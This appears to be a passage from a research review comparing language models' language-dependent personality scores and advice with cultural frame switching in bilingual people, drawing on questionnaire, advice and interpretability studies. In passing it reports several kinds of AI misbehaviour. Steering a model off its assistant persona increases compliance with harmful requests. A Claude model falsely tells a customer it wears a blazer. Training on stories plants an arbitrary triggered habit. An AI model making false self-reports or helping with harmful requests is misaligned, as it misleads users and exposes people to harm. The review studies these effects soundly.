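For extraversion, conscientiousness and openness, changing the language made less difference than changing the judge. Some of the difference between languages must also be chance, because each average comes from only 20 dialogues. Neuroticism is the exception. The languages differed most on this trait for an emotional chat partner with no assigned trait and a neurotic salesperson with a rational style, and both seemed less neurotic in Japanese.

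The instructions about role and style often had a considerable effect. For instance, telling a chat partner to be emotional made it seem more agreeable and less conscientious. This recalls Grosjean's explanation for bilingual people. When the researchers held the situation constant, GPT-5.2 gave a broadly similar impression in English and Japanese. But they did not give it a questionnaire in both languages, so nobody knows whether its self-descriptions would have been equally similar.

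### Advice in twelve languages

Won and Hu found a clearer effect of language on what models tell people to do. They took 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum and translated them into 12 languages, including Japanese, Arabic, German and Spanish. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered under two conditions. In the first, they read and answered the questions in one of the 12 languages, and the researchers translated the answers into English. In the second, they read the original English questions and answered in English as a "native speaker" of that language.

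In a separate test, the models had to choose one of three courses of action. Confrontation meant raising the problem directly with the person concerned or with someone in authority. Redirection meant a less direct approach such as compromise or mediation, and disengagement meant pausing or avoiding contact. The table gives the percentage of choices for each course of action, averaged over all eight models. The last two columns are also averaged over the 12 languages.

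| Recommended action | English | Another language | English, as a native speaker of another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confrontation | 34.1% | 28.8% | 32.3% |
| Redirection | 52.0% | 57.6% | 53.4% |
| Disengagement | 13.9% | 13.5% | 14.3% |

Using another language reduced confrontation by 5.3 percentage points, about three times as much as playing a native speaker in English did. In their written advice, models playing native speakers used more words about friendship and support, but the advice was less concrete, less attentive to the other person's feelings and less helpful for planning what to do. In one example, a woman's boyfriend answers every complaint with "I didn't mean to". In Korean, GPT-5.5 told him that her feedback was meant to improve the relationship. In English, playing a Korean speaker, it warned him that they were solving nothing if he couldn't listen.

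In Jeripity Venkata's study of ten personal dilemmas, by contrast, naming a country changed the advice more than language did. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Naming a country tells the model about the user's circumstances, whereas Won and Hu told the model to play a different adviser without changing those circumstances. The studies also measured different things, since advice can be more collectivist without being less confrontational.

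The less confrontational advice might reflect cultural norms, but an average over 12 languages can't establish that, because frame switching should have different effects in, say, German and Japanese. Won and Hu found that the languages in which models recommended more confrontation were often those whose simulated native speakers did too, which suggests some link with what models have learned about each group. But they did not compare the advice with that of real speakers of these languages, and they say their results describe models rather than communities.

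Translation is another possible cause, because an automatic translator may have made an angry question sound calmer, and only the models answering in another language received the translated version. When Won and Hu kept only the questions that stayed closest to the original when translated back into English, the differences between the two conditions had the same direction in all 12 languages. Serious translation errors are therefore an unlikely explanation, but a translation can keep the meaning of a complaint and lose some of its anger.

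### Two insurance slogans

Lu, Song and Zhang tested whether the values GPT expressed in each language carried over to a business decision. According to MIT Sloan, they asked it which of two advertising slogans an insurance company should choose. One contained "Your future, your peace of mind", and the other began with "Your family's future, your promise". When asked in Chinese, GPT leaned towards the slogan about the family, and in English it leaned towards the one about the individual. Its recommendation changed in the same direction as its answers to the questionnaires on collectivism.

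However, a good advertising consultant with no cultural leanings of their own might have made the same recommendations, because a request in Chinese suggests that the customers are Chinese, and the family slogan may well appeal to more of them. The researchers could have ruled this out by naming the same market in both languages, such as customers in Canada. They also tested only one pair of slogans, which differ in more than their mention of family, since one mentions peace of mind and the other a promise.

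### Could modesty explain a model's scores?

Models' self-ratings and behaviour can appear to shift in opposite directions between languages, as bilinguals' agreeableness scores and behaviour seemed to in the research on simpatía. Shao and colleagues found that models overall rated themselves as less agreeable in Chinese than in English. If those ratings predicted behaviour, models might give harsher advice in Chinese. But Won and Hu found that models recommended less confrontation, on average, in other languages than in English. The two teams tested different models, and advising someone to compromise is not the same as being agreeable, so these findings only hint at a mismatch. They don't establish that models, like Mexican American bilinguals, are more modest in one language than in another.

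There is already some evidence against the modesty explanation for Spanish. In the experiment by Amidei and colleagues, GPT-4o described itself as more extraverted and less neurotic in both Spanish versions than in English, which is the opposite of what modesty would predict. Li and colleagues did find lower extraversion in Spanish for three models. But their forced-choice test asked for rankings of statements that sound equally good, and a modest respondent has little reason to rank one below another, so modesty is a poor explanation for that result. Researchers could also give bilingual people a forced-choice test. If modesty causes their lower agreeableness in Spanish, the difference should largely disappear.

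Researchers could adapt the comparison between self-ratings and ratings of a friend by asking a model to rate itself and a short-story character on the same items in both languages. If only the self-ratings were lower in Spanish, differences between the two versions of the items would be an unlikely cause. Even then, the model might just have learned that people writing in Spanish describe themselves more modestly. The modesty explanation assumes that a bilingual woman is kinder than her Spanish answers suggest, which researchers could check by watching her with other people. To make the same claim about a model, they would have to give it the questionnaire in both languages and measure how it treats users in each.

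## What inside a model could make its answers depend on language?

Language can affect a model's answers through the text it learns from, its post-training and the prompt. One possible cause is an absorbed cultural frame, a connected set of values and habits that the model learned from text in a particular language and that using the language later brings out. Several simpler causes could also change an answer.

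### One item in two languages

Suppose a model gives "I am talkative" an average rating of 3.6 out of 5. Its average for the Spanish version, "Soy hablador", could differ for at least six reasons.

Different people write the English and Spanish text that a model learns from, and they write about different things. If the Spanish text contains fewer job applications and dating profiles, in which people advertise how sociable they are, the model will continue "I am" with a sociable description less often in Spanish than in English. If this moves 10% of the probability from "4" to "3", its average answer falls to 3.5, even if English and Spanish speakers are equally talkative.

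The prompt language is also evidence about who is speaking, and a model trained to continue text has to suit its continuation to the likely writer. Put simply:

average rating = sum over possible speakers of (probability of the speaker × that speaker's average rating)

Suppose the model has learned that Americans rate themselves at 3.65 on this item and Mexicans at 3.15. If the speaker is 90% likely to be American when the prompt is in English, but only 20% likely when it is in Spanish, the model's average rating is 3.6 in English and 3.25 in Spanish, even though its estimate for each group is the same in both languages.

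Post-training may also be mostly in English, which could make the model answer as the assistant less consistently in Spanish. Suppose the model rates itself 3.7 on a trait when it answers as the assistant and 2.7 when it answers as an ordinary writer. If it answers as the assistant 90% of the time in English and 70% of the time in Spanish, its average rating will be 3.6 in English and 3.4 in Spanish.

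The other three causes concern the questionnaire. If "hablador" suggests talking too much, a model that has learned how people use the word will give the item a lower rating than its English version. The model may also have learned different ways of using rating scales from the text in each language. If its Spanish ratings are 20% further from the midpoint, the average rises to 3.72. Finally, it may have memorised the English questionnaire, along with its scoring rules and typical results, but treat the Spanish item as an ordinary sentence.

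These causes can add up or cancel out, so the size of a language effect reveals little about which of them produced it.

### Changing the training text

To show that training text affects personality scores, researchers have to change the text and measure the result. Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) did this in English in *Experiences Build Characters*. They further trained eleven versions of Meta's Llama-3-8B, each on a different mixture of text, such as court documents, company emails with technical forums, or scientific papers with mathematics problems. They used the same amount of text for each version and then gave it a Big Five test of about 1,000 items.

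Extraversion fell from 3.33 in the original model to between 2.91 and 3.16 in the eleven versions. It fell whatever text was used for the extra training, so the training itself may be responsible. A version with extra training on general text would have helped to check this. A rough calculation, which assumes 200 independent items per trait, suggests that the differences among the eleven versions are no larger than chance would produce.

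Conscientiousness varied more, from 2.93 after classic literature and Wikipedia to 3.46 after biomedical papers and Wikipedia. By the same calculation, this range is nearly twice that expected by chance, so the text probably did affect this trait.

However, these scores probably don't measure anything like a personality. Someone who chose among five options at random would average 3, with a standard deviation of 1.41. The original model's averages for the five traits ranged from 3.07 to 3.33, with standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44.

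According to the paper's introduction, imperatives such as "Fix the syntax error" drive extraversion, but the detailed results don't support this. Imperatives made up 12.1% of sentences in the mixture with mathematics problems, about twice the share in any other mixture, but that version scored only 2.99 for extraversion. Across all eleven versions, the published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between imperatives and extraversion, which is in the opposite direction to the claim.

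The conscientiousness result still matters for comparisons between languages. If subject matter and style can change a score within English, differences in what people write about in English and Spanish could change it too, without any difference in culture. Wang and colleagues did not train a version on text in a second language, so they could not test this directly.

### Does the assistant differ between languages?

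There is better evidence that a model's assistant character varies with language. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) examined the activations of Qwen3-32B, the numbers it computes while processing text. The model answered 50 questions as usual and then while playing 30 roles, such as a parent, a hacker and a shaman. The researchers subtracted its average activations in the roles from its usual ones to get a direction that points from role-playing towards the assistant.

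They did this separately in 31 languages and compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Similarity to English ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Measurement noise explains little of this range, because two separate measurements in the same language had a similarity of 0.969 for English and 0.886 for Swahili.

The directions were generally closer to English in languages with more text online. Average similarity was 0.846 for languages that each account for over 1% of web pages and 0.577 for those below 0.1%. The model's usual state and its role-playing states were also less distinct from each other in languages with little text. This could mean that the assistant character is less stable in those languages, but the model may also be worse at playing roles in them. It fully played the role in 82% of answers in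 the most common languages and 38% in the least common.

Chinese was an exception. Its similarity to English was only 0.621, although there is plenty of Chinese text online, and the usual and role-playing states were further apart in Chinese than in any other language. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may be defined partly by following rules, since Qwen models avoid some political topics in Chinese. This is a conjecture, because they had no access to the training data.

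For the same reason, they can't tell whether the differences come from the original training or from post-training. They mention the persona selection model, a theory that a model learns a range of characters, including AI assistants, from text. If Swahili writers describe such assistants differently, or rarely mention them, the model could learn a different assistant in Swahili even before post-training.

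Uneven assistant character is a weak explanation for differences between English and Spanish in Qwen3-32B, because the directions for the two languages are so similar. It is more plausible for English and Chinese, the pair most often used to compare models' values. The main trends also appeared in Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave none of the models a personality questionnaire, so it is unknown whether languages with a more distinct assistant also produce more distinct personality scores.

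### Features that languages share

A model processes text in a series of layers. Researchers can break down the activity in each layer into features, which are patterns that appear when the text contains something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form. If a model used entirely separate features for English and Spanish, it might contain a different set of ideas for each language.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, looked for shared features by training small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up between 90% and 20% of the text, and one model had no English at all. For each feature, they measured how evenly it responded to the five languages:

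*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of the feature's active passages that are in a given language. Dividing *H* by its largest possible value gives 1 for a feature equally active in all five languages and 0 for a feature active in only one.

In the 12-layer models, features in the middle layers were the most widely shared across languages, while those in the early and late layers were more specific to one language. This pattern appeared whatever the proportion of English, even in the model with none. The researchers could also switch the output from one language to another by changing a small set of features in the last layers. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) found most of the language-specific features of Llama 3.2 1B in its middle to late layers.

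The questionnaire items "I am talkative" and "Soy hablador" probably activate many of the same features in a model's middle layers. The answers could still differ because the two items activate those features to different degrees, or because late layers turn the same internal state into different ratings.

However, features with similar patterns of activity across languages may not have the same effect in each language. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on mathematical problems by swapping the values of shared features between languages while the model was running. Features with more similar activity were not consistently more interchangeable.

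Models also seem to represent personality traits in ways that are partly shared between languages. *Personality Vector* (2025) used English dialogues that expressed particular traits to derive changes to a model's internal numbers. Applying these changes to Korean and Chinese models shifted their personality in the intended direction.

A related method could reveal whether language affects a trait before the model chooses a rating. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They found directions in its activations that predicted the characters' scores. Shifting the activations along the extraversion direction changed which statements the model chose from a list that included "I make friends easily" and "I don't talk a lot", but other context in the prompt easily overrode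 this effect. The researchers worked only in English. If a Spanish prompt shifted the activations along the same direction, the language effect would not come only from how the model uses the rating scale.

### How a cultural cue reaches the answer

The language of a question is often a weak cue to culture. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o replied "orange", although pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. It answered "green" when the question mentioned Japan. Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, where they tested seven models on questions about names, cities and cultural facts.

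Researchers asked each question in English and in another language, with and without a statement such as "I live in Turkey". Models gave the locally appropriate answer much more often when the prompt stated the country. Gemma 2 9B, for example, gave it 35 percentage points more often when asked in English with the country stated than when asked in the local language without it.

To find where a prompt's language and a stated country take effect, the researchers copied activations from one run of Gemma 2 9B into another. For example, they could insert activations from a Russian prompt into the run on its English version at a chosen layer and see whether the answer changed from "George" to "Sergey". Both cues took effect between roughly layers 23 and 30, but language had a weaker effect. The two cues may therefore work through the same part of the model.

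They also used only questions about names to compute the direction in which stating the country moved the activations. Adding this direction raised the share of local answers to questions about cities from 43% to 67%. This is the closest result in models to the networks proposed by Hong and colleagues, in which one cue makes a set of related ideas more accessible. But knowing which city is in Turkey is different from describing oneself the way a Turkish person might. Most of these questions also offered one American and one local answer, so the direction may partly represent "not American".

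Won and Hu found that models' advice was more formal and emotionally expressive when they answered in another language, such as Korean, than when they answered in English as a speaker of that language. The two methods differed less in concreteness and attention to feelings for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several European languages. The prompt language therefore does more than lead a model to answer as a native speaker, although a Korean speaker who writes in English may also be a different sort of person from one who writes in Korean.

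Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to separate culture from language inside four models. They used Wikipedia to find neurons, the model's basic computing units, that responded mainly to one language. They used proverbs, social norms, survey answers and other cultural material to find neurons that responded mainly to one of six cultures. On average, 56.7% of a culture's neurons were not among those specific to its language. Switching off one culture's neurons made a model worse at predicting text from that culture but had little effect on its predictions for the others.

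These results suggest that culture and language are partly separable in a model, but "culture neuron" may be too strong. The German cultural material included sentences in German, so a neuron that responds more to conversational German than to encyclopaedia articles could be labelled a culture neuron without encoding anything about German culture. The researchers measured how well the models predicted text, so it is unclear whether these neurons affect answers to a personality questionnaire.

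### Rating habits and memorised questionnaires

People tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, a tendency psychologists call acquiescence. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested whether models do the same in English, German and Polish. According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the models leaned towards answering "no" in English, the opposite of the human tendency. The questions were about legal texts, so the models may behave differently when they describe themselves.

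Such a habit can change the score on one item much more than the trait score. The 44-item Big Five Inventory has five extraversion items that describe the trait and three that describe its opposite. If a model rates every statement 0.4 points higher in Spanish, "I am talkative" rises by 0.4, but so does "I am quiet", which counts against extraversion. The trait score rises by only 0.4 × (5 − 3) / 8 = 0.1 points. Neuroticism has the same balance of items, so it would also rise by 0.1.

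Researchers can measure this habit by averaging the ratings for opposite statements before reversing any of them. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compares models with a human sample this way, and also counts how often each chooses the ends or the middle of the scale. Comparing these measures between languages would show whether a language effect is partly a response style. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) reports that models' survey answers also vary greatly when researchers change the order of the options or how the model has to state its choice, without changing the meaning.

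Memorisation could affect the English version of a well-known questionnaire more than its translations. In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) tested 21 models for memorisation of four English questionnaires. When the researchers hid the key word of an item, such as "reserved", the models supplied it 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 supplied it 79% of the time. GPT-5 could also choose answers to produce a requested score, with an average error of 0.1 points. The Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire about values showed the strongest signs of memorisation.

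Models could produce some of these results without having memorised the questionnaires. They nearly always identified the trait an item measures, but anyone who knows what extraversion means can tell that "I am talkative" measures it. When the researchers asked for an item by its number, the average reply was no closer to the real wording than a short definition of the trait would be, though GPT-5 did clearly better. The study did not include translated questionnaires, so it can't show whether models recall them less well.

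### Four tests for an absorbed cultural frame

If a model has absorbed a cultural frame along with a language, its answers should pass four tests. Each rules out different rivals.

| Test | Explanations it counts against | Explanations that could still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Scores shift in the direction of differences between monolingual populations | A general rating habit; uneven post-training | Unequal items; memorised research findings; a likely speaker |
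| Different instruments show the same shift | One memorised questionnaire; a habit tied to one answer format | Uneven post-training; a likely speaker |
| The shift survives independent retranslation | The wording of one translation | Rating habits; uneven post-training; a likely speaker |
| A non-linguistic cultural cue causes a similar shift | Translation; any rating habit or weakness in post-training tied to the language | A likely speaker |

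Researchers comparing a model with monolingual populations should predict the direction of the shift for several traits in advance. If each Big Five trait were equally likely to shift either way, independently of the others, all five would match the predictions by chance once in 32 attempts. At least four would match about once in five attempts, so four matches would be weak evidence. The populations and the model should also answer different translations, because a badly worded item in a shared translation could shift both.

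The prediction should be about the direction in which the model's answers change rather than how close they are to a population's. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) shows why with an imaginary model that always chooses the middle of the scale. This model has no opinions, but it appears closer to some social groups than to others because groups differ in how often they choose extreme answers.

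Agreement across personality tests is most convincing when the tests have little in common and use different items and response formats. If a model is more extraverted in English, it should rate "I am talkative" higher in that language, rank sociable statements higher in a forced-choice test, and agree more with newly written items that it can't have memorised.

Several translators should each retranslate the original independently. GPT-4o's higher extraversion in Brazilian Portuguese and Slovak remained after one change of translation, but the size of its shift in Spanish depended heavily on the translation.

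Researchers could use the picture experiment proposed earlier as the fourth test, with a personality questionnaire in English. Veselovsky and colleagues ran a similar test in which they placed a single culturally specific word, such as the name of a local dish, before a question. This closed most of the gap between prompts with and without a stated country. But a word is still a linguistic cue, and they measured cultural knowledge rather than self-description.

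A model that infers who is speaking could pass all four tests, because a picture of the Great Wall also makes a Chinese speaker more likely. Researchers could check for this by specifying the speaker in every prompt, such as a woman from Madrid visiting a museum, and changing only the pictures she sees. If her answers no longer shifted, the pictures had caused the earlier shifts by serving as clues to the speaker's identity. If they still shifted, the pictures would be changing how the same speaker answers, as cultural frame switching is supposed to do in people.

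## How far does the comparison with bilingual people hold?

Even a model that passed all four tests would differ from a bilingual person in how it acquired its cultural knowledge and in what persists when the language changes. The table compares models with people who are both bilingual and bicultural, because the theory of frame switching is about such people.

| Point of comparison | Bicultural bilinguals | Language models |
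|---|---|---|
| Cue | A language, a picture or another person | A language, a stated country or a local word; pictures apparently untested |
| How they acquired cultural knowledge | Years of living with other people | Text by a vast number of writers, then post-training |
| What persists across languages | Memories, relationships and most of a person's rank on each trait | The same internal numbers, many shared features and most differences between models |
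| Who the individual is | One person | The model, the assistant it plays or a single conversation |
| Whether identity moderates the shift | People who feel that their cultures conflict may shift against a cue | Models shift in different directions, for unknown reasons |
| Whether the shift is felt | Often | Unknown, because a model's own report is weak evidence |
| What the scores predict | Behaviour, to some extent | Little about behaviour in the tasks tested so far |

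Bilingual people and language models are most alike in what can trigger a shift, which may be a language or another sign of a country. Most of the differences come from how a model learns.

### One life or many writers

A woman who speaks Spanish at home and English at work has one life history. She can describe in English a quarrel that took place in Spanish, and friends who speak both languages with her know her as the same person. A language model has no such history and learned from text by many writers. A large share of them presumably knew only one of the model's languages, so it may imitate different writers in each language.

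Suppose a radio station asks its listeners, each in their own language, to rate how talkative they are from 1 to 5. The 100 listeners who speak only English average 3.6, and the 100 who speak only Spanish average 3.3. The average depends on the language of the question, although no listener has changed. A model that has learned to imitate both groups could show the same 0.3-point difference, and its scores would look just like a mean-level shift in a group of bilinguals.

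This weakens a common argument for frame switching in models. Researchers may take a shift that matches the difference between two monolingual populations as a sign that the model has absorbed two cultures. But a mixed population reproduces that difference in full, whereas bicultural people might show only part of it, because each person brings the same temperament to both languages. If bilingual listeners shifted by 0.1 points and the model by 0.3, the model would resemble the monolingual listeners more closely.

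Bilinguals' scores also contain something that a mixed population lacks:

score = person's usual level + language effect + chance variation

People's English and Spanish scores correlated at 0.8 in the 2006 research because each person has a usual level of each trait. Runs of one model with the same prompt have no usual levels of their own. If the model played the same 100 characters in both languages, the descriptions in the prompts would supply those levels. A stable ranking of the characters across languages would then show that the model followed the descriptions in both, but not that it had kept a personality of its own.

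A model is more unified than a crowd, however, because what it learns from a French writer can inform an answer in English. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of what 18 open models know about mythology, shows both this sharing and its limits. It compares questions in English with questions in the language of the culture concerned. Combining the answers from both languages recovered 36% more of the knowledge than the better language did alone. Asking more often in English did not have the same effect, so the gain came from changing the language.

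A language model seems to have access to a partly different portion of its stored knowledge in each language, much as a bilingual person who grew up speaking Spanish may remember her childhood better in Spanish.

### A superposition of perspectives

In *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) argue that a model should be treated as a superposition of perspectives, not as an individual with its own values and personality. The term comes from quantum physics, where a particle can be in several states at once until someone measures it. A perspective is a context and the values, traits and knowledge that go with it. Every prompt brings out some perspective, so there is no neutral way to ask a model what it is like. The prompt language is only one influence on the answer.

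This is close to the idea of a model as a population, but a perspective doesn't have to belong to a person. A computer-generated log file has a perspective, and so does a program that thousands of people helped write.

The researchers tested a March 2023 version of ChatGPT on a questionnaire about ten values, such as achievement, tradition and benevolence. They varied the context in ways that should have made no difference. Some questions followed a short conversation about chess, grammar or jokes, some followed the opening of a Wikipedia article about a type of music, and some appeared inside computer code. All ten values changed significantly with the topic of conversation and with the format, and nine changed with the type of music.

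The largest change was in the importance of power, which was higher when the questions appeared as C++ code than in an ordinary chat (*d* = 5.86). Kovač and colleagues compare this with a *d* of 0.53, the largest change in the human studies they reviewed, one of which followed 20-year-olds for eight years. This comparison exaggerates the difference because they repeated each test with 50 orders of the answer options and treated these as 50 people. Scores probably vary much less across orders than across people, which inflates *d*.

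The test of rank order has a similar problem. The 50 answer orders kept their rank less well across contexts than children did over two years, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.54 for ChatGPT and 0.57 for the children. But an answer order has no personality that could persist, so these correlations are weak evidence about whether an individual has changed.

A fairer measure is whether one respondent's values stay in the same order of importance. For the people followed from age 20 to 28, the orders at the two ages had an average correlation of 0.59. For ChatGPT, the correlation was at least 0.77 between any two types of music, 0.40 between conversations about grammar and jokes, and 0.05 between the chat and C++ contexts. The model was about as stable as people across some irrelevant contexts and much less stable across others.

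A difference between a model's scores in Spanish and English means little if a conversation about jokes would change the scores as much. Kovač and colleagues suggested using the same methods to study the effect of language, but left this to later work.

### One assistant in many languages

Post-training complicates the superposition account because it gives a model one character to play by default. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic argue that a model learns many characters from text, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They compare the model to an author and the Assistant to a character in a story. An author can write both shy and outgoing characters, so it may not make sense to ask whether the model is extraverted, though it does make sense to ask this about the Assistant.

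Developers can shape this character directly. In *Open Character Training* (2025), researchers created 11 personas. They wrote a set of principles for each, trained the model to prefer replies that follow them, and then trained it on introspective text they had generated. A bilingual woman's view of herself comes from what she has done and how others have treated her, whereas a model's answer to "I am talkative" may come from principles its developers wrote, with little influence from the English or Spanish text it learned from earlier.

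If the Assistant is the individual, the comparison with a bilingual person depends on whether it is the same Assistant in every language. Results from Yoo and colleagues suggest that it partly is. The direction representing the assistant differed between languages, but the word most closely linked to it was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages and a similar word, such as "activities" or "actions", in four more.

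The researchers also tested whether the differences affected the model's behaviour. They pushed the model away from its assistant character, using either the direction for the prompt's language or the English direction, and recorded how often it helped with harmful requests. The direction for the prompt's language raised that rate by only 2.1 percentage points more than the English direction.

In languages with less text online, the model's usual state was also closer to role-playing, as measured along the English direction. In this respect, the model is more like a person who speaks a language poorly than a person with a second culture.

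Even in English, the Assistant is less fixed than a person. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) calls the model's hold on this character "somewhat fragile", because deliberate prompts and some ordinary conversations can draw the model away from it. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that training a model on stories about human characters can transfer their habits to the Assistant, even arbitrary ones such as mentioning bees after an unrelated trigger. A ready-made character that post-training could have selected is unlikely to have such a habit. Anthropic also says in *persona selection model*, a summary of the theory, that it is unsure how complete the theory is and whether it will hold for models with more intensive post-training.

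*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the characteristics that persist across everything one speaker writes. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, as long as their values stay the same and their behaviour varies consistently with the situation. By this definition, a bilingual woman who is reliably more outgoing in English also has one persona. The Assistant might have one as well, but the paper describes a view in which post-training assembles it from fragments of many speakers' personas. If so, it could be a single character and still have conflicting habits inherited from different groups of writers.

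Post-training seems to set a default perspective without removing the others. Kovač and colleagues measured how far models would adopt values on request, using a score that is near 0 if the request has no effect and can reach 1. The March 2023 version of ChatGPT scored up to 0.68, while LLaMA-65B, which had no training as an assistant, scored no more than 0.09. The models also differed in other ways, so post-training may not explain the whole gap. If a post-trained model can still adopt other perspectives this readily, having one default assistant persona doesn't make it one individual in the way a person is.

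### Identity and the feeling of change

Whether bicultural people shift towards or against a cue depends partly on how compatible they find their two identities. Mok and Morris (2009), in *Cultural chameleons and iconoclasts*, extended this finding from how people explain behaviour to the personality they express. Models can also shift in different directions, as Claude and Gemini did when a prompt named a country and the language changed. Won and Hu report that their prompts' effects on the language of advice varied substantially between models.

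Psychologists measure integration separately from the shift, by asking people about their identities, and can then predict which way those people will shift. Researchers have no comparable measure for models, so calling one model "integrated" and another "conflicted" would only rename the result.

Integration also affects how a shift feels. In *Feeling at Home in Two Cultural Worlds*, Mok (2022) studied how authentic Asian-Americans feel when they conform to a cultural group. Mok expected conformity to feel authentic to people with compatible identities and inauthentic to those with conflicting ones, and concluded that integration moderates the feeling.

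A model could also write that it feels like a different person in Spanish, but Marks and colleagues give examples of why such statements are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar, and a Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Bilingual people often write about feeling different in each language, so a model can learn to write the same thing even if nothing in it corresponds to the feeling.

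### Four views of the comparison

Amidei and colleagues make the most modest case for the comparison, as a feasible way to study what models can do. Its best support is the experiments it suggests. They propose using images as cultural cues and training open models on different bodies of text to see how their traits change. Both experiments would be informative even if models have no culture. But a researcher who sets out to study frame switching may treat any difference between languages as an example of it. The comparison is therefore most useful when an experiment also tests other explanations, such as rating habits and test items that aren't equivalent across languages.

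Lu, Song and Zhang make a stronger claim, that models carry cultural tendencies from their training text. A model could have such a tendency without a life history, as long as the pattern recurs across tasks. But later studies with other models and tasks mostly failed to find the pattern. Lu and colleagues could still be right about the influence of training text if post-training hides much of it. Even then, the model might carry the separate tendencies of two groups of writers rather than a single bicultural outlook.

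Sun and Wang object to the measures themselves. They argue that models have no self, whereas a collectivism questionnaire assumes that respondents have a concept of themselves. They also argue that a model's tendencies can't be intrinsic if telling it to answer as a Chinese person changes them. Their objection is persuasive against a claim such as "GPT-4 is collectivist", which treats the model as a person with loyalties.

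The objection that a model has no self is less persuasive against a claim about the Assistant, the character a model plays, because a fictional character can be generous or shy without having a self. People can also answer for someone else without their own traits being any less real, as bilinguals did in Chen and Bond's study when they rated a typical native speaker of each language. A better question is whether a model's scores predict its other behavior. So far they have predicted little, which supports Sun and Wang's caution but doesn't settle whether a model has a self.

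Hu and colleagues reject the comparison with bilinguals and propose the term "machine culture" instead. They say machine culture arises from statistical patterns in text, responds unstably to a change of language, and mixes contradictory cultural tendencies. They don't consider it a psychological construct, so the term doesn't imply that a model has beliefs or inner values. It fits results that are hard to find in any one culture, such as ERNIE rating both excited and calm feelings higher than GPT-4o did.

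But an average over many different people may not match any single culture either, so an odd combination of answers doesn't prove that models have patterns of their own. Some results also matched human ones. When the Chinese and American image generators were asked to draw themselves succeeding at something important, the Chinese one produced calm scenes 41 times and the American one twice, which fits the greater value East Asians place on calm.

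### Description, prediction and explanation

The comparison is accurate as a description, but it shows only that average personality scores can differ between languages in both bilingual people and models. "Language effect" is a better term for this similarity than "cultural frame switching", which implies a cause.

The similarity may not extend beyond the averages. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026) notes that a model can answer 60% of questions correctly in each of two languages and still get entirely different questions wrong. Average scores on a personality test could likewise stay similar while individual answers change a lot. Bilingual people also kept most of their rank order across languages, which is a stronger kind of consistency than similar averages.

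The comparison is a poor predictor of models' answers. Hu and colleagues used eight tasks that include 16 measures on which earlier studies had found a difference between East Asians and North Americans. Changing the prompt language shifted the models' answers in the expected direction on seven measures and in the opposite direction on six, with no clear effect on three, which is about as accurate as guessing. Four of the seven successes involved excitement or broad smiles, and may only show that models give more intense answers in English.

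Models also fail to reproduce differences that are large in people. In one condition of *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation*, 81.5% of English speakers and 52% of Chinese speakers chose the same interpretation of "that", while models gave nearly the same answers in both languages. Negru and colleagues found few language effects and consider this potentially concerning, because it suggests that models may give people from different cultures the same values.

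*Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies* argues instead that a model should not change its position on a cultural question when only the language changes and the user stays the same. If developers adopt this aim, research on bilingual people will become an even worse guide to how models respond to a change of language, whatever their training text contains.

Some evidence supports frame switching as an explanation for why a model's cultural knowledge varies between languages, but little supports it as an explanation for why personality scores vary. The language of a question affects which facts about a culture a model retrieves, but nobody has shown that the same process changes how a model describes itself. The explanation is also uncertain in people, where the best evidence for it concerns conscientiousness in one group of bilinguals.

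A simpler explanation for many of the results in models is that the language changes whose writing the model imitates. This doesn't require any respondent to have absorbed two cultures. It would also explain why naming a country often has a larger effect than using its language, since the country's name is stronger evidence of who is speaking. It can't explain every result, though. Naming South Korea and using Korean had opposite effects on GPT-4's extraversion score, more likely because the test items weren't equivalent in the two languages.
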